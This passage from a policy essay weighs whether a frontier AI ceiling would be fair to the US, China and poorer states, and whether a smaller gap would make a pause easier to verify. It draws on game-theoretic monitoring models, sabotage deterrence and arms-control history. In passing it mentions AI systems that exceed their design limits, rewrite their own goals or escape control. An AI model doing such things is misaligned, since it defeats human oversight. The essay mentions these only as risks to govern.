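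But the table includes only what each state's own developers would have built, and most countries rent or download their AI. A country that could have rented the leader's model at 160 after three years would instead get one at 100. It would lose as much as the leader, although it had built nothing dangerous and might be very poor.

Such a country would also escape some of the danger. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that a biological weapon designed with a frontier model would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. So a ceiling could still be a good deal for the country, but only if the models between 100 and 160 are dangerous enough to be worth doing without, which doesn't depend on whether American companies also lose out.

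### One limit, unequal positions

The argument from equal treatment depends on three premises: the limit is the same for everyone, every state can reach it while it lasts, and states that have reached it are really equals. A ceiling guarantees only the first.

When a five-year ceiling ends, the third state is still only at 80, and it gets that far only because it has its own laboratories and chips, which add 10 points a year. A state with neither would stay at 30. The ceiling would stop the leader from pulling further away, but the state would remain 70 points behind the leader, and its gap with the second state would grow from 55 points to 70.

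Such a state might download the second state's model, as many people already do with Chinese models. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) reports that the AI site Hugging Face found Chinese models accounted for 41% of its downloads, more than American ones. Having two suppliers at the same level instead of one would give a small state some bargaining power, but the state would still need chips and depend on foreign developers.

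Even the second state wouldn't be fully equal when it caught up, because by Parrack's estimate the United States would still have about nine times as much compute as China.

### What happens on arrival

The ceiling starts to restrict a trailing state just as that state catches up with the leader. In the example, this does not worsen the second state's relative position. After three years it is level with the leader, whereas without the ceiling it would be 30 points behind.

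Suppose instead that the second state was gaining 25 points a year to the leader's 20. Without a limit, it would draw level after three years and be 10 points ahead after five. A five-year ceiling would hold it level with a rival it would otherwise have overtaken. A government that expected this would see the ceiling as a way to deny it the lead. Some Chinese commentators do talk as if China has the momentum. Qi quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua as saying that American companies called for a slowdown because fast improvement in Chinese models had made them nervous.

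Fairness also depends on who can change the limit. If Washington could raise it whenever China got close, China could never catch up, even though the bargain allowed it to. If lifting the limit required both governments to agree, China would have an equal say over what came next once it caught up. A fixed end date falls in between, since both could restart together but the United States would have far more chips.

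### Terms a trailing state could accept

Another way to judge a bargain is to ask whether each party could freely agree to it, knowing what it would mean. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon similarly tested moral principles by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject them. The third state could reasonably reject a freeze, because it would give up 50 points over five years to deal with a danger it had barely contributed to, and would end the freeze as far behind as it began. Under a ceiling, the state's own developers would give up nothing.

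However, a state may not have accepted terms that it could accept, and if it accepts them under pressure, its acceptance may mean nothing. The Cairo Review quotes one supporter of American export controls who favours "isolating our worst adversaries" until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". If China agreed to a ceiling only to get its chip supply back, its agreement would show that the pressure had worked, but not that the terms were fair.

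The leader has to agree too, and it has two complaints of its own.

### Is it fair to reward a careless rival?

An American developer might object that a ceiling puts careful companies at a disadvantage to careless ones, because the developer would have to stop while Chinese companies that publish few safety tests kept going.

A ceiling can exempt trailing developers from stopping without exempting them from safety rules. If every developer below the limit had to run the same tests and report the same accidents, nobody would catch up by skipping them. But Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Global Times that proposals of this kind would "slow competitors more than the leaders themselves", because established companies can absorb the cost of tests and audits while later entrants would struggle.

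Liu's point is right about small developers but weak for large ones. Scott Alexander put the cost of testing a model at about $25 million, which is 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run but 25% of the cost for a newcomer that spent $100 million on training. Alibaba could easily afford such tests, but a poor country's first national laboratory might not be able to, so a fair bargain would have to include funding for the tests or lower the requirements for weak models.

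The objection also understates how much China's government worries about AI. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that in September 2026, China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Beijing had also released an updated AI risk framework. This makes it harder to argue that China would refuse every safety condition. It doesn't show that Chinese laboratories are careful, and protecting the regime isn't the same as preventing AI from escaping control.

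### A government that answers to no voters

The other complaint is about who gains power. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and described China as an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

This complaint is harder to answer, because all three arguments for a ceiling are about fairness between states. A bargain that was fair to the Chinese government could be terrible for the people that government watches. The harm depends on where the ceiling is. Parity at GPT-4's level would have given Beijing a good chatbot, but at the level of top human experts it could give Beijing AI systems that do the work of millions of censors and police analysts without tiring or refusing an order.

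Keeping China behind would not protect those people very well either, since a government can do a great deal of surveillance with models far below the frontier. Even if the complaint justifies holding China back, it gives no reason to hold back India, Brazil or France, whose governments do answer to voters.

Voters do not choose the heads of American AI companies either. In the same essay Amodei called these companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they control huge data centres and can influence enormous numbers of people. Unlike citizens of other countries, American voters can at least change the laws that bind the companies.

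The nature of China's government may be a good reason to refuse it parity, but that doesn't mean Beijing will find the refusal fair. A leader who relies on this argument should admit to putting security ahead of equality.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials had made equal access central to their position long before Amodei's essay. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said that all countries should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. *Hong Kong can serve as a ‘launch pad’ for AI firms* (Li, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for AI to drive shared prosperity for all countries.

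China's official reply to the September call for a slowdown was short and hostile. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and urged all parties to promote "open and inclusive development", as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports.

Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Global Times that the American companies wanted to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". Three experts interviewed by Qi went further, arguing that the companies calling for a slowdown and the American officials refusing one both aimed to contain China. One of them, Zhou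 Mi of a Chinese trade research academy, thought that Americans expect other countries to treat them the way Americans would treat others.

The Global Times is a state newspaper, so these quotations are better evidence of the official line than of private opinion. The claim about containment is also logically weak, because if slowing down and refusing to slow down both count as proof of it, hardly anything the United States does could count against it.

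Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports a wider range of views from the Hong Kong forum in December. Gao Wen, the government adviser who put development first, opposed restrictions adopted "simply because of one concern or another", as Faisal reports. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted the pace set by evidence and market forces rather than by powerful people with vested interests. Gong's model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University was more cautious and warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

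Gao would still allow restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, so this position is more compatible with a ceiling than the slogan "Development is paramount" suggests. A rule against such systems would define the ceiling by a dangerous property instead of by the leader's current level. It would restrict whoever reached the ceiling first, probably an American company for now, while everyone else could continue developing. Xue's warning still applies, because a company that can't predict when its model will acquire the property can't be sure of stopping in time.

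China has also accepted some joint measures. After Xi met Donald Trump in September, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xie wanted the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and called the relationship "a race of catching up with one another", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Kanchwala reports that by early December it was unclear whether the dialogue was still active.

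### States further behind

States far behind both countries have mostly asked for access to AI and a say in how it is governed. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by China and co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia as well as China, called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and for developing countries to share in the technology. Chen reports that at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, China's representative Jia Guide presented his country as a helper to developing countries and spoke of "bridging the AI divides".

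None of these governments was judging a frontier ceiling, so they shouldn't be counted for or against one. But a ceiling by itself would give them neither of the things they asked for. It would not provide chips, training or money, and a deal between Washington and Beijing could leave them with no more say in decisions than they have now. The UN's advisory body on AI found in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that 118 countries had joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

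The Toda Peace Institute similarly objects to Amodei's plan to begin with democracies, arguing that a system that leaves out much of the world will struggle to achieve verification and legitimacy. A bargain in which China caught up would have more legitimacy in Beijing, but not obviously in Nairobi or Jakarta, where a closed group of two could be as unwelcome as a closed group of democracies.

### Why binding American companies first was not enough

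By December, some American companies had slowed down. Anthropic had postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to Faisal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company had slowed "at a real competitive cost". Ma's September prediction that no company would slow down now looks wrong, yet Gao and Gong still rejected the call to slow.

Export controls are one reason that a US promise to let China catch up would be worth little, since they are meant to prevent it. The United States began its sweeping restrictions on chip sales to China in October 2022, five months before the first pause letter. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending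 lead*, reported that the company was urging tighter controls in July 2026, two months before Amodei called for a slowdown. In the three-state example, if controls cut the second state's progress from 15 points a year to 5, it would need three years to reach the ceiling instead of one. If they cut it to zero, the ceiling would become a freeze.

American advocates of slowing down have also publicly promised to keep the US lead. Amodei wrote that pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic said the task now is largely to avoid squandering America's advantage. Such promises may be necessary to win over Washington, but Chinese officials can also read them and may conclude that the bargain is unfair.

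They also weaken the delays as evidence of good faith. A sacrifice is persuasive only if someone who merely wanted to stay ahead would have refused it. If the United States could stop for most of a year before China drew level, a six-week delay at one company risks little. Anthropic used the delay partly to improve the security around its model weights, which is sensible for safety but also makes the weights harder for China to steal. American companies have also kept buying computing capacity. The Global Times lists Anthropic's commitments of $35 billion to Lambda, $45 billion to Nscale and more than $100 billion to Amazon, which are hard to reconcile with a plan to give up the lead.

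Fairness also depends on who sets the threshold. An American nonprofit set the one in the 2023 letter at the level an American company had just reached. Amodei's plan has companies in democracies set it first, although he allows that the steps could happen in a different order. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Su described AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

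Some Americans share this distrust. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were trying to shape the rules for their own benefit. Sacks isn't trying to help China, so the suspicion shouldn't be dismissed as Chinese propaganda.

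Under a fairer offer, the two governments would set the ceiling together, the United States would sell China enough chips to reach it, and both would have to agree before anyone raised it. Amodei has not made this offer, because he wants to keep the chip controls. Gao's remarks suggest that Beijing might reject it, which would be a sign that Beijing objects to limits as such and not only to American ones.

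## Does a smaller gap make an agreement easier to reach and keep?

A smaller gap could make governments more willing to sign an agreement and also make the agreement easier to break. A trailing state has less reason to refuse a pause that doesn't leave it in second place. But a close rival that cheats can get ahead sooner.

### Equality or leverage

A freeze signed today would keep China in second place, so China would have more reason to sign once it had caught up with the United States. The United States would also have more reason to sign then, because it could no longer pause alone and stay ahead.

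In Gan's simulations of an illustrative scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. A leader that can stop for a year on its own therefore gains little from a one-year deal. It gains much more from a 24-month mutual pause, which lowers the chance to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone. If the second country continues and can still cause a disaster, the chance with a 24-month mutual pause is 79%.

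The Institute for Progress and Anthropic argue that a larger American lead would make talks with China more likely to succeed. A country far ahead has more to trade, such as chips and access to its best models, and a rival with little hope of winning the race has more reason to settle. But this leverage works only if the leading country is willing to trade what its rival wants, and a country that feels sure of winning may see no need to bargain.

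Expectations about the gap probably matter as much as its current size. If Beijing expects its lag to shrink from nine months to three, it has reason to wait for better terms. If it expects American AI to speed up American research and widen the gap, it has reason to sign now. Washington has the opposite incentives. Talks are most likely to succeed when each government fears that waiting will help the other.

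### What the autumn 2026 talks produced

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of it. The two countries held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

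A few days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, approved the incident channel and scheduled another round of the dialogue for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

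Progress after that was slow. By 17 November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent wanted the November round to cover pre-release checks on advanced models, but China's public summary of the plan didn't mention them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump rejected global AI regulation and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on one thing: humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, and AI should not launch major operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither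 side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

None of these outcomes limits how capable AI can become. That is weak evidence against the leverage argument, because Washington didn't try to trade its leverage. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that American labs had to keep their lead. China's reluctance can't fully explain the lack of a limit, since Trump rejected global regulation.

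The two governments agreed to warn each other about accidents and to keep humans in charge of weapons, neither of which would change the gap between them. Bessent told CNBC that the military promise had "nothing to do with competition". A ceiling on frontier AI would be much harder to agree on, because it would determine who gets ahead.

### Why parity might hold a deal together

One goal of *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is for several companies in several countries to reach comparable levels of AI development, so that no one can dominate the rest. During the plan's five-year pause, each side would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers would train models only in audited clusters and would open up their research.

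Parity would make it less risky for countries to open their AI labs to each other's inspectors. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. An American lab that showed Chinese inspectors its research today would give away methods that China lacks. If both countries already had the same methods, the inspectors would learn much less.

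But a plan with several countries at the frontier has more parties to satisfy and inspect. Gan cites Axelrod and Keohane (1985), who found that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. A deal between Washington and Beijing meets both conditions. If a long ceiling brought four or five more countries to the same level, each would need a reason to sign, and each could secretly advance after agreeing to pause. Anthropic would object to the goal of a smaller gap, since it wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead.

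### When the leader can see its lead going

Parity may be stable once two countries reach it, but getting there is dangerous. The political scientist Robert Powell described the general problem in 2006. A side that expects to lose power may act early to stop the change, even if both sides would prefer a peaceful bargain, because the rising side can't make a binding promise to be generous later.

Suppose that control over advanced AI is worth 100 points. If the United States acts today, by racing or by sabotaging Chinese projects, it expects to get 70 points but lose 10 in the process, leaving 60. If it waits for China to catch up, it expects to get 50, so it acts now. China would do better by promising the United States 65 points and keeping 35, because a conflict would leave it with at most 30. But nothing would hold China to that promise once it had caught up and could demand half.

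The declining side has a reason to act early when it expects to lose more power by waiting than by acting. If the United States expected its share to fall only from 55 to 50, it would wait, because acting would leave it with 45. China could also remove the American reason to act by handing over, before it caught up, something worth more than 10 points that it couldn't take back. This fails if the coming shift is so large that China has nothing valuable enough to hand over.

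A ceiling creates such a shift on purpose. In the earlier three-state example, the second state closes a 15-point gap within a year, and the leader knows this from the first day. The leader is most tempted to withdraw while it still has a lead to protect. A freeze avoids the problem as far as models are concerned. But a leader that expected its rival to overtake it anyway might welcome a ceiling, because the ceiling would stop the rival at the same level.

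Even a freeze contains a less visible shift, because in Gan's model the follower's catch-up time shrinks as both countries add chips.

### Gan's agreement game

Gan uses a simple game to work out how long a mutual pause could last. Each country either pauses or secretly advances. A country that gets away with secretly advancing gains control of AI, while the country that kept its promise loses out. The table gives the payoffs in Gan's main example.

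| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

The payoffs come from four assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control of AI is worth another 4. The countries split control evenly unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times the value of surviving with that share of control, minus the cost:

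- both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- successful breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- pausing while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring can change this because a country that catches its rival cheating in time restarts its own programme, and both then get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because continuing to wait would give that country only 0.6. A country considering cheating therefore expects 1.0 if caught in time and 3.2 if not. Once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, the average payoff from cheating falls to 2.5, and cheating is no longer worthwhile.

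How much monitoring this takes depends on the response window, the time a complying country has to detect and answer a breakout before it loses its position. If inspectors would uncover a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the window is *w* months, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). That reaches 32% when

*m* = 0.383 / *w*

A shorter window requires faster detection, and faster detection costs more. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, and monitoring costs each of them 27 times *m*. Neither will pay more than it gains, so

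*m* can be at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

The two limits meet at a window of 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the real window is shorter, monitoring that could deter a breakout would cost more than the agreement is worth.

In the main example, the follower is six months behind, has far less compute and would need 12 months to catch a halted leader. The leader has that long to respond, and the agreement is easily worth its cost. As chips accumulate, the time to respond falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. By month 24, monitoring would cost so much that each country would be left with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

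In this game, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would still let a country that did cheat succeed 68% of the time. Raising the chance of catching it to 90% would take six times as much monitoring, about three and a half times the most that either country would pay for. Even when an agreement could work, both countries might race because each expected the other to.

### A closer rival leaves less time

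Gan then keeps the follower six months behind but gives it a stronger research programme of its own, so it relies less on copying the leader.

| Follower's own research speed, as a share of the leader's | Share of progress from copying | Response window at the start | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months | month 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months | month 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months | month 2.5 |
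| 71% | 0% | 6.0 months | cannot start |
| 100%, with equal compute | 0% | 4.4 months | cannot start |

A follower with as much compute as the leader needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the follower in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and the two could begin an agreement, but Gan's formulas imply that the agreement would last only about five months.

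These results make Gan's main example look optimistic, because 13% is probably too low for China. If the follower's own research ran at about a third of the leader's speed, as it would with a tenth of the compute, the agreement would last between two and a half and eight months. States much further behind pose less of a problem at first, because they would need years to exploit a breakout.

When two countries are exactly level, any secret advance puts the cheat in front. Monitoring cannot help if any lead is decisive, but if winning takes a bigger lead, the other country has time to respond. Gan finds that an agreement between equals could last until month 5.7 if the cheat needs nine months of full-speed progress to win, month 12.4 if it needs 12 months, and month 22.8 if it needs 18. If six months is enough, the agreement could not start.

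There is also a serious argument that a smaller gap makes an agreement easier to keep, because leaders can cheat too. In Gan's main example, the follower has 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader. But a country that is already ahead needs less extra progress to dominate. Suppose both countries have the same compute, progress is steady and a 12-month lead is decisive. If they start level, each has to cheat for 12 months. If one starts six months ahead, it has to cheat for only six months, while the other needs 18. Inspectors have to be quick enough to catch the faster cheat, so in this case the gap halves the time they have.

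A large compute advantage would make the leader's breakout faster still, so Beijing has good reason to worry about a freeze that Washington considers safe. Whether parity helps or hurts therefore depends on how big a lead is decisive. If a week's lead is enough, equals can't trust each other at all, but if dominance takes a year's lead, the trailing state has more to fear from a large gap than from parity.

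### A bigger stake for the follower

Two rivals can be alike in how much control each would get if both raced, as well as in capability. Gan also varies this control, leaving everything else in the main example unchanged.

| Leader's share of control | Critical window | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11.15 months | month 2.9 |
| 55% | 8.94 months | month 10.8 |
| 50% | 6.89 months | month 18.9 |
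| 45% | 5.39 months | month 25.7 |

When the leader's share is 55%, a mutual pause is worth 2.32 to the follower, because it preserves that division of control. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2, so the follower is tempted to cheat. When the leader's share falls to 45%, the pause is worth 2.68 to the follower, so it has less to gain by cheating.

More equal stakes make the agreement last longer, while closer capability shortens it. The agreement lasts longer still when the follower has the larger share, so equality itself doesn't quite explain the result. But if the leader's share fell to 35%, Gan's formulas would allow no agreement, because the leader would then be the one with too much to gain by cheating.

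A state that catches up would probably increase both its research speed and its expected share of control. If the follower doubled its research speed and its expected share rose from 45% to 50% as a result, the agreement would last until month 8.0 instead of month 10.8. With equal compute, the agreement could not start even if the follower expected a 55% share, because the 4.4-month window would still be shorter than the critical window of 5.39 months.

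Giving the follower a larger share of the benefits might therefore make a deal last longer than letting it catch up would. If a race would divide control evenly but the treaty gave the follower 55% for as long as both complied, the agreement would last until about month 25 on Gan's numbers. The follower would have to believe that the leader would keep giving it that share, which is another form of Powell's problem.

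### How much weight the dates can bear

These dates are not forecasts. Gan admits that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and the other payoff numbers are also illustrative. Small changes in these numbers change the result a lot. In the main example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement ends at month 10.9. The same happens if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

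The agreement can fail if the assumed risk of catastrophe is either too high or too low. Gan takes the speed of AI progress from a broader scenario in which a race is much more dangerous than in the game. With those higher risks, the leader would at first prefer to do nothing about a breakout, because restarting the race would probably end in disaster for both countries. Its threat to restart the race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is much lower, with a 28% chance of catastrophe in a race, the countries gain too little by cooperating and the agreement fails almost immediately.

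A breakout may also matter less than it does in the game, where Gan treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. If the goal is to finish first, the follower gains nothing by breaking out, because the leader recovers after a three-year halt and still finishes first.

The directions of the effects are more useful than the dates. Faster catch-up reduces the time to respond, cheaper monitoring helps, and a follower with more to lose is less likely to cheat. These results count against Plan A's five-year pause. None of Gan's variations on the main example extends much beyond two and a half years, although the example assumes a pause of only three.

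### When progress is hidden

Rivals might hold back without a treaty if each can clearly see what the other is doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that choose how fast to advance, from a full stop to top speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction *g* of top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company's AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits, and the risk can grow as the AI gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

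Their pattern of restraint looks a lot like a ceiling. The company behind races until it catches up. The company in front may run some way past the safe level, but then it stops until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Once both are at the safe level, they advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

Whether this suits them depends on the risk. Let *k* be the rate at which each company's profits grow when both advance at top speed. Two companies that start level at the safe limit earn more by keeping to the safe pace than by racing together if

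risk of disaster per year > (1 − *g*) × *k*

The right-hand side is the extra growth they get from racing. If profits grow 10% a year at top speed and safety advances half as fast, the risk threshold is 5% a year. The model compares this threshold with an average of the risk over the race, because the risk can rise as AI gets further ahead. Below the threshold, even two companies that trusted each other completely would prefer to race. Society might not, but the companies in this model count only their own lost profits.

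Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that in a middle range of risk, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each company expects of the other. Racing becomes unsustainable only when the risk is high. Faster safety progress and more patient companies favour restraint.

Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which a company's advances stay invisible, and earn nothing, until it deploys them after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a company that cheats build a larger lead before its rival can respond. If safety advances at half the companies' top speed, a company that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress over a rival that keeps its word.

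Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, equal published test scores would be a poor basis for trust, because companies spend months testing models before release, and two countries whose public models look equal could have unreleased models that differ widely in capability.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a rougher way to prevent a breakout. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project has also outlined how such threats could sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

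Sabotage makes parity in AI less important, because a country doesn't need a frontier model to wreck a power supply. China could threaten sabotage to hold back a leader it could not catch. Suppose that in Gan's game, sabotage left a cheat with a payoff of 0 instead of the 1.0 it would get from a race. A 22% chance of being caught would then deter cheating, and the critical window would fall from 6.89 months to about 4.4, roughly the window that a follower with equal compute allows.

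But the threat works only if the state making it can tell what its rival is doing. It could easily find a large data centre, but it might miss a better training method running on ordinary-looking computers. AI also improves gradually, so a bid for dominance has no obvious starting point, unlike a nuclear strike. A nervous government might attack a harmless project, or hesitate until it was too late. The target might doubt the threat anyway, since bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

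The balance might not last either. Gan cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who observe that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. A leader could bury or scatter its data centres, or defend them with better AI, and a large lead would make this easier.

A ceiling adds a further danger because the trailing state is supposed to advance under it. The United States would have to let China close the gap despite having the means to stop it. An American government that regretted the deal could sabotage China's AI development and claim to be enforcing the agreement.

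## What happened when earlier arms limits met a rising rival?

No two states have paused AI together, so the closest evidence comes from arms control. Several times in the twentieth century, leading military powers proposed or signed a limit on a weapon while a rival was trying to catch up. The four cases below differ in which states the limit bound, whether the rival caught up, and whether a smaller gap helped.

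### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to run all dangerous nuclear work. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. Under his plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

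The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop work on the bomb before it had built one, and to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while American factories went on making bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets in the early stages and then walked away having given up little. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its scientific progress and its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

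Stalin would not accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage even briefly, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order: countries would destroy all their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and international controls would come afterwards (Summerscales, *The Race to Nonproliferation*, 2026). The United States refused. It was sending its soldiers home from Europe and, according to the US Energy Department's archive OSTI, saw the bomb as its protection against the Soviet troops who remained. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked it.

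The plan never bound anyone, so it did not slow the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Two American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but many others expected a much longer lead. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Yet Groves had supported publishing an official primer on how the project worked. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, and spies supplied much more information. American officials had judged the Soviet Union by its own industry and paid too little attention to what it could copy.

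The arms race did not slow when the gap narrowed. The Soviet test spurred the United States to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952. The number of nuclear weapons rose from more than 100 in 1949 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

But the years of the American nuclear monopoly were dangerous too. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe think that American overconfidence may have helped prevent an attack, and that reliable news of Soviet progress could have triggered one. If they are right, better monitoring isn't always safer, because it can show the leading state how fast its lead is disappearing.

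The historian David Holloway's reading of Stalin's cables, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, counts against the idea that a fairer offer would have worked. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb on any terms. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several obstacles would each have been enough to cause it. For example, any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. They think equal nuclear and conventional strength could have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find, but they list this among the distant possibilities, along with Stalin's death in 1945.

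### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

In the Washington Naval Treaty, Japan, a trailing power, agreed to stay behind. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) recounts that after the First World War, Japan was working towards a fleet of eight new battleships and eight new cruisers, while the United States wanted a "Navy Second to None". According to the U.S. Naval Institute, President Warren Harding planned to talk sweetly to the other naval powers at first, then tell them "God damn you, it's a race!" if they refused to limit their fleets.

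Five powers accepted limits on their navies in the Washington Naval Treaty, reprinted in FCDO's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No single ship could exceed 35,000 tons. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building a new one until November 1931. A second treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended this ban to the end of 1936.

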